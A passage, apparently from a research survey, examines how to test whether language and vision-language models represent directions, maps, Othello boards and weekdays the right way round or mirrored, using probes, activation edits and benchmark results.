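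The choice of continents matters because longitude is circular. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.931 in its test of whether a model represents longitude as a circle. On a circle, the sine of longitude rises from 90 degrees west to 90 degrees east and falls over the other half of the world. A probe fitted near Greenwich could rely on this sine and then put the cities of eastern Australia in reverse east–west order, even if the model's map were correct. Africa and Europe avoid this problem because they cover much the same range of longitudes. They also had the smallest longitude errors for Llama-2 in Barenholtz's experiment. A correlation near zero would suggest that the two continents share no east–west axis, and so have no common orientation to test.

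To test direction words, the researcher fits the probe on place names alone, then applies it to "the east coast of Australia" and "the west coast of Australia". The place names and their true coordinates establish which end of the fitted axis is east. If the model has swapped the meanings of "east" and "west" but represents the places correctly, the probe will assign the lower longitude to the east coast phrase.

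The researcher should also check whether the predicted shifts increase with the countries' true widths, because static word vectors might get the order right by accident. Averaging the vectors of the five words in each phrase gives two averages that always differ by one fifth of the difference between "east" and "west". The predicted shift is then the same for every country, so if its sign is right for one, it is right for all. A model that combines the direction word with a map should instead predict a shift of about 40 degrees for Australia and about 5 for Ireland.

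The two phrases should also be the same length, since Gurnee and Tegmark found that extra words before a name can affect the score. "East Coast" often means the Atlantic coast of the United States, which could pull predictions westwards. Comparing the two phrases for many countries would reveal this effect.

A model might not pass. In GloVe vectors, at least, the probe's east–west axis has little to do with the word "east". Barenholtz found that the words with vectors most similar to those of eastern places included British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the words most similar to western places included American universities. Removing the directions associated with compass words from the vectors reduced R² no more than removing those associated with random words.

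**Counting clockwise triples.** The third test uses a few cities to fix the orientation, then checks the rest of the map three cities at a time. The number of cities needed to fix the orientation depends on the dimension of the space. For each set of three held-out cities, the researcher computes the sign of the determinant of the edges, as for the triangles earlier, once from the true coordinates and once from the predictions.

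With longitude as the first coordinate, the edges from Lisbon to Oslo and Athens are (19.9, 21.2) and (32.8, −0.7) degrees. Their determinant is (19.9)(−0.7) − (21.2)(32.8) ≈ −709, so the route from Lisbon to Oslo to Athens runs clockwise. Reversing every longitude gives +709. Shifting the map or stretching it along either axis leaves the sign unchanged, so the test still works when the probe gets absolute positions wrong, as it did for the held-out countries. The predicted and true coordinates must list longitude and latitude in the same order.

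The share of triples with the right sign is 1 for a correct map, 0 for a mirrored one and about 0.5 for random positions. A small error can change the sign of a triple that is almost in a straight line, so the researcher should exclude such triples or give more weight to larger triangles.

The held-out cities should come from countries that were not used to fix the orientation. Otherwise a probe that had only memorized the centre of each country would get most triples right. Triples within a single country are also worth counting separately. Llama-2-7B would probably get only moderately more than half of these right, given its low correlations within countries.

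Twenty held-out cities form 1,140 triples, but the triples are not independent. Each city belongs to 171 of them, so one badly misplaced city can affect 15% of the triples. The researcher can find out how high a share could arise by chance by shuffling the names of the held-out cities many times and repeating the count each time.

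## How many examples fix the orientation of a learned space

Someone who knows all the distances on a flat map needs the positions of only three places to locate everything else. With two, the map could still be turned over. In d dimensions, d + 1 positions are enough, while d still allow a mirror image, so a three-dimensional colour space needs four. A language model that has learned how directions or colours relate to one another might therefore need only a few labelled examples to apply the words correctly. But those examples supply the orientation, so success with them doesn't show which orientation the model would have used without them.

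### Counting the anchors

Each known position serves as an anchor. Suppose two isometries f and g send the anchors p₀, …, pₖ to the same places. Applying f and then undoing g leaves every anchor where it started. With p₀ as the zero point, this combined transformation is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q, and

(pᵢ − p₀)Q = pᵢ − p₀ for every i.

With d + 1 anchors, there are d edges pᵢ − p₀. If the anchors are in general position, meaning that no edge is a weighted sum of the others, the edges span the whole space. Q then leaves every point in place, so f and g are the same isometry.

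With d anchors, the edges span every direction but one. Let n be a row vector of length 1 in the remaining direction. Q preserves lengths and angles, so nQ can only be n or −n. In the first case Q is the identity. In the second it is

Q = I − 2nᵀn,

which reflects the space across the line, plane or higher-dimensional surface through the anchors. With one anchor fewer, two directions remain, and Q can turn them through any angle.

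In the toy town, the church is 1.41 kilometres from the station and 2.24 from the hospital. Someone who knows where the station and hospital are can conclude that the church is at (0, 1) or (0, −1). Learning which is correct also settles the position of every other building.

The centre of a compass already serves as one anchor. Eight labellings of the four compass points fit the distances between them. Learning where north lies reduces these to two, because south must be opposite north but east and west could still be swapped. Learning any second direction except south leaves only one.

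A learner needs one fewer anchor when the handedness is already known. A hiker who finds north can also point east, because the hiker knows that east is to the right of north.

The count assumes exact distances and well-spread anchors. If the church stood only 0.1 kilometres north of the line through the station and the hospital, and measurements of its position had a standard error of 0.1 kilometres in that direction, about one measurement in six would put it on the wrong side. The count also assumes that the learner already has the map. A linear probe must first find the map among thousands of units, so it needs far more labelled places.

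### GPT-3 in rotated and relabelled worlds

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model trained only on text could use the relations between words the way a person lost in the woods uses the relations between directions. Once shown north, the person knows which way south is. If a guide wrongly pointed east and called it north, the person would infer that south was to the west.

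They wrote small grids of zeros, each with a single 1 whose position illustrated a word such as "left" or "northeast". A prompt contained 20 labelled grids, followed by a new grid for the model to label. For colours, the prompt paired names with RGB codes. They tested GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and four much smaller GPT-2 models.

One test used new grids for words already in the prompt. The other tested words held out of the prompt. For example, the prompt might illustrate north, east and northeast, and the model would have to name south, west and southwest. If the centre of the grid is known, north and east are just enough to determine the other directions.

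To check that the models were not reciting pairings from their training data, Patel and Pavlick also changed the labels. They rotated the compass and the colour space by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and exchanged paired spatial terms such as left and right. In a further control, they assigned the names at random. The table gives the proportion of correct first answers for GPT-3:

| | Original labels | Rotated or exchanged labels | Random labels |
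|---|---|---|---|
| New grids, spatial terms | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| New grids, compass directions | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Held-out spatial terms | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Held-out compass directions | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Held-out colours | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Picking at random from the right list of words would score 0.16 for spatial terms, 0.13 for compass directions and almost zero for the 367 colours. The GPT-2 models stayed close to chance on directions. GPT-3 did about equally well with the original and the transformed labels but worse when random naming destroyed the relations, which is good evidence that it used those relations.

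There is much less evidence about handedness. The compass and colour controls are rotations, so the compass still runs clockwise from north to east in all of them. A model that could only use a clockwise compass would do equally well on these controls. Among the spatial terms, exchanging left with right produces a mirror image, but exchanging up with down as well produces a half turn. Patel and Pavlick don't specify whether they made one exchange at a time or all of them together.

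If they exchanged only one pair, the equal scores suggest that GPT-3 can use the relations in either orientation once the examples fix it. A model that reversed left and right by default could follow the examples just as well, so the scores are not evidence that GPT-3's default orientation is correct. In the test with new grids, every word also appeared in the prompt, so the model could have copied the labels without using any relation between them.

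GPT-3 also needed far more examples than it takes to fix a space's orientation. Four anchors would fix the space, but five examples were not enough for GPT-3 to learn the task, and the prompts with held-out colours contained 63 named colours. When the prompt illustrated only north, south, east and west, GPT-3 named the directions between them correctly 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

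The scoring was also lenient, counting part of a name as correct, such as "red" for "deep tuscan red" and, by the same rule, "south" for "southwest". When Patel and Pavlick required an exact match, the score for held-out compass directions fell from 0.30 to 0.14 or lower, though some of this drop may come from extra words after a correct answer.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a philosophy paper, discusses the experiment as a possible case of grounding through structure. It points out that people define "left" relative to "right" and "east" relative to "west". But those definitions are equally true in a mirrored world.

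A small change to the experiment would test the model's default handedness. The prompt would show only north, on the left edge of the grid, and ask for the name of the top edge. An ordinary compass and a mirrored one both fit this example, with south on the right, but the ordinary one has east at the top and the mirrored one has west. The model's answer would depend on the handedness it had learned from text.

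### Questions without examples

A simpler test is to ask which way someone faces after turning right from north. The correct answer is east. A model that had swapped either east with west or left with right would answer west, but a model that had swapped both pairs would answer east. The question therefore tests whether the two pairs of words agree. As in the Ozma problem, words alone cannot show which side they stand for.

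Many published questions test even less. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited*, gave 28 language models 5,760 questions built from six templates, and no examples. One kind asks for the direction of a lake from its east shore, which is west. Swapping east and west throughout gives another correct question and answer, since the lake is east of its west shore. A model that consistently reversed the two words would therefore lose no marks on such questions.

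The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 92%, while guessing would score 12.5%. The most common error was the opposite direction for five models and a direction 90 degrees away for eleven. Cohn and Blackwell take the second pattern as a sign that the confusion was not systematic. The angle alone is not enough to conclude this, because a model that reversed east and west only in its answers would be off by 180 degrees on east and west, off by 90 degrees on the four diagonal directions, and correct on north and south. Sorting the errors by the correct direction would reveal such a pattern.

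A question can reveal a reversal if it combines compass directions with left or right. In an item from *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a comparison of people with Google's Gemma 3, Mark faces south and Ali faces east. Mark then turns 90 degrees to his right, so he faces west, opposite to Ali. Someone who confused right with left would conclude that they face the same way. Another item has Mark turn around, which cannot reveal a reversal because the result is the same in a mirrored world.

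*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on headings after a series of turns and other transformations, in English, Chinese and Arabic. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning in writing first. Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored between 23% and 28%, which An and colleagues describe as near chance. If someone starts facing north and makes only quarter turns, reversing every turn changes the final heading only when the number of turns is odd. A model that always confused left with right would therefore still get roughly half the answers right, so these scores don't look like a consistent reversal.

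Llama-3-8B scored 2–3% on headings. It did about as badly on the other two kinds of spatial task, so it probably failed to answer in the required form. Linear probes found almost no information about the heading in the activations of either family. Both are small models from 2024, and newer or larger ones may do much better, especially if they can reason before answering.

### When the prompt supplies the handedness

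A test of a model's default orientation must not give the orientation in the prompt. The prompt in *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) states that the model faces the positive y direction "with the positive x direction to your right". These two facts fix the orientation of the plane, so a correct route shows that the model can follow a stated convention, but not which orientation it uses by default.

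Examples that look varied can still fail to distinguish a space from its mirror image. In *Conversational Orientation Reasoning* (2025), a person at coordinates (5, 8) has a dormitory at (6, 8) on the right, and the model must say which way the person faces. The answer is north if x increases towards the east, but south if x increases towards the west. One version of the prompt adds four worked examples, with landmarks in front, behind, to the right and to the left. In all four, the landmark differs from the person's position only in y. The examples establish that y increases northwards and that right and left have their usual meanings, but they don't show which way x increases, so the model has to rely on convention for that.

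Two conventions can be mirror images of each other. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, told four language models that the compass directions followed unusual axes, then asked for the coordinates of objects in a room. Some of the changes were rotations, some swapped two opposite directions, and some rearranged the directions at random. The models generally did worse with the changed axes than with the ordinary ones.

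Swapping north and south usually reduced performance the least, and PaLM-2 performed better with this reflection than without it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models had seen graphics code in which y increases downwards. A model may therefore have learned two default orientations of opposite handedness, one from maps and one from computer graphics.

According to *SpatialText* (2026), models with 7 to 14 billion parameters tend to assume a standard room layout, such as a bed that faces north, even when the text describes a different one. If most test rooms had that layout, such a model would appear to get the directions right. Asking about each room and its mirror image would reveal the assumption.

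### Pictures and their mirror images

A picture supplies the outside reference that text lacks, but the task still has to depend on which side is which. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) adapts a test for young children in which the model must match an object with an identical picture and reject its mirror image. A model that can tell the two apart could pass even if it called left "right".

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, asked 383 questions about whether one object in a picture was to the left or right of another, and repeated them after flipping the picture. A correct model must change its answer. One that always answers "left" gives the same answer twice and is right once. A model that reverses left and right changes its answer but is wrong both times. The table compares these ideal patterns with shares calculated from Cui and colleagues' counts:

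| | Right on both pictures | Same answer to both | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "left" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Left and right reversed | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 89.8% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 87.5% | 8.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.4% | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 63.7% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.6% | 46.0% | 5.5% |

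None of the five models reverses left and right consistently. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B have similar accuracy on the original pictures (73.1% and 72.1%), but their results on the flipped pictures show that they make different errors. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B is wrong, it mostly answers "left", which was also always the first option, while InternVL3-2B is more often wrong on both the original and flipped versions of a picture.

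Cui and colleagues also report that in most of the remaining errors, the model gives the same relation whichever of the two objects the question is about. A model with left and right reversed would give opposite answers when asked about each object, both wrong. The main difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of which object is which.

When a question has only two possible answers, every changed answer is a reversal, whatever caused it. Cui and colleagues therefore used photographs with four options: left, right, on and under. They left the pixels unchanged but mirrored the horizontal position information that the model attaches to each patch. In four models, between 72.1% and 94.9% of the left–right answers switched to the opposite side. Most of the others changed to "on" or "under", so the intervention had disrupted them without reversing them.

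In Qwen3-VL-4B, randomly rearranging the positions moved only 3–12% of the changed answers to the opposite side. Shifting the positions by half the picture's width moved 83% there. A shift is not a reflection, but like a reflection it moves many objects into the other half of the picture. Answers on the opposite side are therefore stronger evidence against random disruption than for a mirror image.

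A model may also seem to reverse directions because it uses a different frame of reference from the researcher's. "On the man's left" can mean the viewer's left or, if the man faces the viewer, the viewer's right. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) found that most of the models it tested tended to follow the English convention for objects without a front. Under that convention, the front of a tree is the side nearest the viewer, but its left is the viewer's left. The tree's frame is therefore a mirror image of the viewer's, with front and back swapped but left and right unchanged. Researchers testing for reversal have to state which frame the model should use.

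Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, used the answer options to identify the kind of mistake models make. They showed 103 models a card with symbols such as "81" and a toy monkey behind it, and asked what the monkey sees. The options were the string rotated by 180 degrees (which they count as correct), the string as it appears from the camera, a similar-looking string and an unrelated one. The models chose the rotated string 8.96% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the camera's view 75.88% of the time. Random errors would have spread the answers much more evenly.

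The card stands upright and the monkey faces its back, so if the symbols showed through, the monkey would see their mirror image. Someone looking across a table at a card lying flat would instead see the symbols rotated by 180 degrees. The two views look almost the same for "81", but "pond" becomes "bnoq" in a mirror and "puod" when rotated. The answer options include the rotation but not the mirror image, so the test cannot identify a model that worked out the mirror image correctly.

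## Interventions that predict opposite results for a map and its mirror image

A probe can find longitude in a model's activations whether or not the later layers use it, and fitting the probe hides any reversal. A researcher can see how the later layers use the map by changing the activations while the model runs and observing the effect on its output.

Rome lies about 16 degrees of longitude east of Madrid and 16 degrees west of Istanbul, at much the same latitude. Suppose a model completes the sentence "Rome is in the country of", and the researcher changes the activation for "Rome" until the probe's predicted longitude has risen by 16 degrees. "Turkey" should become more likely relative to "Spain" if the model uses its map the right way round, and less likely if it uses the map in reverse. Lowering the longitude should have the opposite effects. "Italy" should become less likely in all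 these cases, so a fall in accuracy alone does not reveal the map's orientation.

### Why the sign is informative

Let X be the activation matrix for the places used to fit the probe, y the column of their true longitudes, and w the column of probe weights. Suppose a later layer reads the longitude of a place with activation x as xu, where u holds the layer's own weights. The edit changes x to x + αwᵀ, so the later layer's reading changes by αwᵀu. The ridge solution can also be written as w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, which gives

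wᵀu = yᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Xu.

If the later layer reads every longitude correctly, Xu = y, and the expression is positive because vᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹v is positive for every nonzero v. If it reads every longitude with the wrong sign, Xu = −y, and the expression is negative with the same magnitude.

A harmless reflection does not affect the test. If Q reflects the activations and the later weights compensate, w becomes Qᵀw and u becomes Qᵀu, so their product is still wᵀu. In the toy town, a move of 3 units in the direction that the probe labels east has these effects:

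| | Probe weight on the first unit | Later weight | Shift in the later layer's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 5/6 | +1 | 3 km east |
| Axis flip | −5/6 | +1 | 3 km west |
| Axis flip, later weight also reversed | −5/6 | −1 | 3 km east |
| Label swap | −2/3 | +1 | 3 km west |

The effect is negative in the two cases where the network answers incorrectly and positive in the two where it answers correctly. None of the similarity scores distinguishes the incorrect cases from the correct ones.

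The direction has to get its sign from labelled examples. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports experiments that instead used principal components, whose sign is arbitrary. Adding these to language models' activations to make the output more female or more uppercase shifted the output the opposite way. With an arbitrary sign, this should happen about half the time.

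Removing a direction cannot reveal orientation any more than setting a neuron to zero can. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how models choose the language they write in, removes a direction d of length 1 by changing x to

x − ((x − μ)d)dᵀ,

where μ is the average activation. Replacing d with −d leaves this formula unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel.

### Editing the locations of cities

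Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether language models use their internal geography. They criticized Gurnee and Tegmark's probing study for not linking the decoded map to the model's behaviour. They used two small models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion).

Chen and colleagues began with RSA on 100 countries, taking each country's position as the average of its cities. For each country, they calculated Kendall's τ between its real distances to the others and the corresponding distances in the activations. The average τ was 0.202, 0.207 or 0.213, depending on how they measured distance in the activations, and would be the same for a mirrored globe. Only a quarter of the correlations they tested were statistically significant, and they describe the findings as "not highly robust or conclusive".

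Their probes predicted coordinates better from the later layers than from the early ones, with little improvement after layer 12. They also trained probes to minimize distance over the Earth's surface, because ordinary squared error treats 180° east and 180° west as far apart, although they are the same line. The resulting maps separated countries better. Nonlinear probes consistently did better than linear ones, contrary to what Gurnee and Tegmark had found for Llama-2.

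Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. They then edited an earlier layer in small steps that brought the probe's prediction closer to the city's true location. The classifier's accuracy rose steadily with these steps, fell with steps in the opposite direction, and did not change with random noise.

One of Chen and colleagues' results shows the direction of an effect as well as its size. When they moved Tokyo's encoded location towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. The shift was too small to change the predicted country, and they tested only selected cities. The result also cannot show whether the model's own map is mirrored, because they had fitted both the probe and the classifier to the true labels. If the map were mirrored, this fitting would have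 compensated, and the scores for Argentina and Brazil would still have risen.

Their last experiment used GPT-Neo's own next-word predictions. They edited the city's activation in layer 12 and had the model complete a sentence like the one about Rome. The table gives the average changes after 80 steps. The logit is the raw score the model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities.

| | Towards the true location | Away from it |
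|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.50 |
| Correct country in the top five | +0.0035 | −0.70 |
| Logit of the correct country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

The improvement suggests that the model does not use the map in reverse, since such a model should have done worse when the encoded location became more accurate. But the improvement amounts to fewer than two cities in a thousand. The large fall is not evidence of orientation, because moving a city far enough in any direction should make the model name the wrong country.

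Chen and colleagues suggest that the two effects differ so much in size because GPT-Neo was already close to its best performance. The procedure may also contribute. With a linear probe and squared error, each step towards the true location reduces the probe's error by a fixed percentage, and each step away increases it by the same percentage. If that percentage is 5%, 80 steps towards the true location reduce the error to 2% of what it was, while 80 steps away multiply it by about 50. An initial error of 5 degrees would grow to about 250 degrees, well outside the range of real places.

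The study shows that GPT-Neo's answers depend on activations related to location, but provides almost no evidence about whether the model uses them as a map or its mirror image. Moving the model's representation of Tokyo towards that of Buenos Aires and recording GPT-Neo's own next-word predictions would have tested this, because the map and its mirror image predict opposite results.

### Steering towards left and right

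*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* includes a test with opposite predictions for opposite edits. The experiment took six directions from sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and added one of them to the activations of Llama-3.2-3B just before it answered a question about where an object was. It counted how often the model named the intended direction in 100 cases each:

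| Direction added | Model named it |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Adding "left" and adding "right" clearly have different effects, so the results for that pair are signed. The low score for "behind" is hard to interpret because the published counts do not show what the model answered in the other 95 cases. If it answered "in front", the axis might be reversed. The paper suggests that "in front of" is hard to steer because it consists of several tokens. Another possible reason is that "in front" and "behind" were nearly at right angles in the full activation space, and were close to opposite only after the activations were reduced to a few dimensions.

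The successes may also be evidence more about words than about space. A direction taken from sentences containing "left" could only be making the word "left" more likely. A model that had swapped the meanings of "left" and "right" would then pass too, because the same word labels the direction and counts as the correct answer.

A better test would require the model to make an inference. The researcher would edit the activation for a cup towards "left of the table" and ask the model where the table is relative to the cup. The correct answer is "right", so an edit that only made the word "left" more likely would fail. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar precaution with word associations. It edits the activation for the word that the model has to rate, not the final token before the answer, and tests whether moving "piano" towards "beautiful"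 changes how the model associates it with "soft".

An and colleagues avoided fitted directions by using activation patching, in which the researcher copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. When they copied activations for a different spatial state, the model's answers shifted towards the path that followed from that state, most strongly in layers 14 to 18. They also removed features that seemed to carry spatial information, which reduced accuracy on orientation tasks by 29%. Only the patching result is signed, because a drop in accuracy doesn't show which way the answers shifted. But patching would work just as well in a model that always confused left with right, because the copied activations would already have left and right swapped.

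### Othello and its diagonal mirror image

The most precise interventions of this kind come from Othello, a two-player game on a board with columns a to h and rows 1 to 8, numbered from the top. Each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4. Black moves first and has four legal openings: d3, c4, f5 and e6.

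The rule for trapping discs works the same way in every direction. A rotation or reflection of the board therefore turns legal games into legal games if it leaves the starting position unchanged. The openings provide a quick check:

| Transformation | d3 | c4 | f5 | e6 | Still the legal openings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half turn | e6 | f5 | c4 | d3 | Yes |
| Exchange of rows and columns | c4 | d3 | e6 | f5 | Yes |
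| Reflection in the other diagonal | f5 | e6 | d3 | c4 | Yes |
| Left–right reflection | e3 | f4 | c5 | d6 | No |

Quarter turns and top–bottom reflection also change the set of legal games. Eight ways of placing the squares preserve the board's distances, but only four of them preserve the set of legal games, and two of those four are mirror images. The list of legal games therefore rules out a left–right reversal but not an exchange of rows and columns, which swaps c4 and d3, squares that differ only in name.

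Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. The network received only lists of moves, with each square as a separate token. They give the four opening moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, the left–right mirror image of the usual ones. Their board was apparently mirrored, or the colours were exchanged. Their use of letters for rows and numbers for columns does not explain the difference, because exchanging rows and columns leaves each set of four moves unchanged. The difference did not affect their results, and comparing distances between squares would not have revealed it.

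Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, and only 0.02% of the time when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5 from the training data. Nonlinear probes could read the colour of each square from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked which moves the network predicted.

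An example on the usual board shows how much a single edit can reveal. After Black opens with d3, White can play c3, c5 or e3. Suppose the researcher edits the code for d5 so that the black disc there becomes white. The table compares a network that uses the code as labelled with one whose later layers exchange rows and columns:

| | Legal moves before the edit | Legal moves after the edit |
|---|---|---|
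| Code used as labelled | c3, c5, e3 | c3, d2, e3, f3 |
| Rows and columns exchanged | c3, c5, e3 | b4, c3, c5, c6 |

Before the edit, the two networks predict the same moves. After it, they agree only on c3.

Li and colleagues counted one error for each illegal move among the network's top predictions and one for each legal move missing from them. In the example, a network with exchanged rows and columns would make six errors, far more than the averages in the experiments. The second study in the table is *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023).

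| Study | Edit | Errors with the edit | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Change one square, reachable board | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Li and colleagues | Change one square, unreachable board | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Change a disc's colour | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Remove a disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |

These results show that the code for each square affects the moves around that square and not those around its mirror partner. The network's near-perfect play had already made it unlikely that the network consistently swapped the two, since a network that did so with its only board code would predict illegal moves in many positions. The edits also show that the network uses the code the probe found.

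These interventions cannot establish that the square labelled c4 is c4 and not d3. If someone exchanged rows and columns in the inputs, the probe's labels and the outputs, every result would be the same. The set of possible games would also stay the same, because exchanging rows and columns in a legal game always gives a legal game.

Nanda and colleagues also found that earlier linear probes had failed because a direction that stands for black on one turn stands for white on the next, so a probe with fixed colour labels cannot find a consistent sign. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares was only about 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99.6% when they relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With the new labels, they could change a disc's colour by adding a direction to the activations. Subtracting the direction for "just flipped"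 also worked, though less precisely, reducing errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

Late in the game, the network's predictions of legal moves often stabilized in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. The network may therefore have a shortcut for positions with few empty squares. Edits to the board code still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and used Procrustes alignment to compare their responses to the same games. The average cosine similarity after alignment ranged from 69% to 93% with matched pairs and from 73% to 97% without them. For BART and Mistral on random games, it was 97% without pairs but only 79% with them. The extra information in matched pairs should not normally make a fit worse, so the two scores are hard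 to compare.

Yuan and Søgaard conclude that a model trained only to play can identify the right positions on a board. For random legal games, this can be true only up to the four symmetries. They also found that the square with the most similar embedding was often a neighbour on the board, but this does not show which of the eight arrangements a model has, because neighbours remain neighbours in all of them. Their list of limitations mentions the board's "rotational invariance", but the half turn is the only rotation that preserves the legal games. Championship games might distinguish c4 from d3 if human players preferred one opening by habit. The study did no interventions, so it does not test how the models use their boards.

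### Which way round the week runs

Weekdays have an agreed direction. Engels and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that language models represent weekdays and months as circles. They asked the models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, then changed the day's position on the circle. The resulting changes in the answers showed that the models used the circle.

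Moving the day is not enough to determine which way the model counts. Suppose Monday is 0, Tuesday 1 and so on, modulo 7. The table shows three things a network might calculate when asked for the day two days after Monday:

| Calculation | Answer before any edit | After moving Monday to Tuesday | After changing "two" to "three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day + number | Wednesday | Thursday | Thursday |
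| Day − number | Saturday | Sunday | Friday |
| Number − day | Wednesday | Tuesday | Thursday |

If a researcher changes the day in the question to the next day, a network that counts backwards moves its answer one day later, just as a correct network does. Increasing the number distinguishes the two networks, because the correct answer moves forwards and the backward one moves back. Editing the day exposes a different error, in which the network reverses the direction of the circle between the question and the answer. That network still answers correctly for Monday, so testing a single unedited question could miss the error. A researcher needs both edits to establish that the two directions agree.

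The size of the step matters too. Moving a month six places forwards or backwards gives the same month, so that edit cannot distinguish the two directions. Moving January three places can, because it gives April in one direction and October in the other.

### Labels, large edits and word outputs

The labels used to train the probe specify which end of the axis is east, which fixes the sign of w, but they don't affect u, the weights with which the model itself reads the activation. The sign of wᵀu is therefore a finding about the model, as long as the researcher takes the output from the model and not from another fitted classifier.

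The labels can still cause a false positive if the model has no map, only the separate country features that Gurnee and Tegmark considered. The probe gives Turkey's feature a higher longitude weight than Spain's, so adding w to Rome's activation raises Turkey's feature more. "Turkey" then gains on "Spain" although all the geography came from the probe. Leaving both countries out of the probe's training data solves this, because their features then get a weight of zero:

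| What the model has | Probe fitted on all countries | Spain and Turkey left out |
|---|---|---|
| Map used the right way round | Turkey gains | Turkey gains |
| Map used in reverse | Spain gains | Spain gains |
| Separate country features only | Turkey gains | No change |

Features for larger regions could still produce an effect, so the test should include countries from several parts of the world and pairs within the same region.

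Edits can also push activations outside their normal range, where the model may behave erratically. The usual control is to edit along a random direction. *Steering the Language Axis* makes its random edits the same length as the real ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared edits of −5 and +5 along a fitted direction associated with correct answers. The difference was 9.1 percentage points for that direction, −0.8 for a random one and −0.3 for one at right angles to the fitted one.

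For a test of orientation, the most useful control is the same edit in reverse. Let f(α) be the change in Turkey's logit minus Spain's after an edit of size α. The signed part of the effect is

½(f(α) − f(−α)).

Damage that depends only on the size of the edit cancels out. For example, if f(α) = 2 and f(−α) = −6, the signed part is (2 − (−6))/2 = 4, and edits in either direction also shift the result towards Spain by 2. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* combines its two directions in the same way, multiplying the effects of negative edits by −1 before averaging.

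The Othello experiments address the same objection in a different way. Random damage could make Othello-GPT predict illegal moves, but it would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of the edited board. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, which were therefore absent from the training data.

An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues found that after they changed a disc in one layer, the next layer sometimes reversed the change, so they had to repeat the edit in every layer up to the last. A researcher who edited only one layer might wrongly conclude that the model did not use the map.

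In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) raises the remaining objection that, because the outputs are words, a model's internal geometry might match the world only because it matches the statistics of text, which themselves reflect the world. Williams criticizes Chen and colleagues for measuring success by whether the answer was true, although their models had only learned to predict likely words, and for not testing whether the models were using patterns in text instead of geography. Williams suggests adjusting the activations to match either the real geography or the word statistics more closely, and comparing how much each change helps. This would work where the two differ, as with Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra.

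The objection is less serious for orientation than for whether the model represents the world at all. In the Rome example, neither the prompt nor the answer contains "east" or "west". People use "Turkey" and "Spain" to name countries with known positions, so a shift from Spain towards Turkey is a shift eastwards however the model uses the word "east".

The researcher can then test the direction word separately, which helps to locate an error that a single output could not locate. After raising Rome's encoded longitude, the prompt could be "Compared with Naples, this city lies to the". If the change makes "Turkey" more likely relative to "Spain" but "west" more likely relative to "east", the model has the places the right way round and the direction words reversed. If both answers shift west, the fault is probably in the part of the map they share.

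Experiments could use pictures instead of words as the model's input, or physical movements as its output, or both. Cui and colleagues' experiment with mirrored position information was a signed intervention in which a photograph determined which object was on the left. With a robot, the researcher could also avoid interpreting the model's words, by checking whether moving an object's encoded position to the left makes the robot reach to its left.
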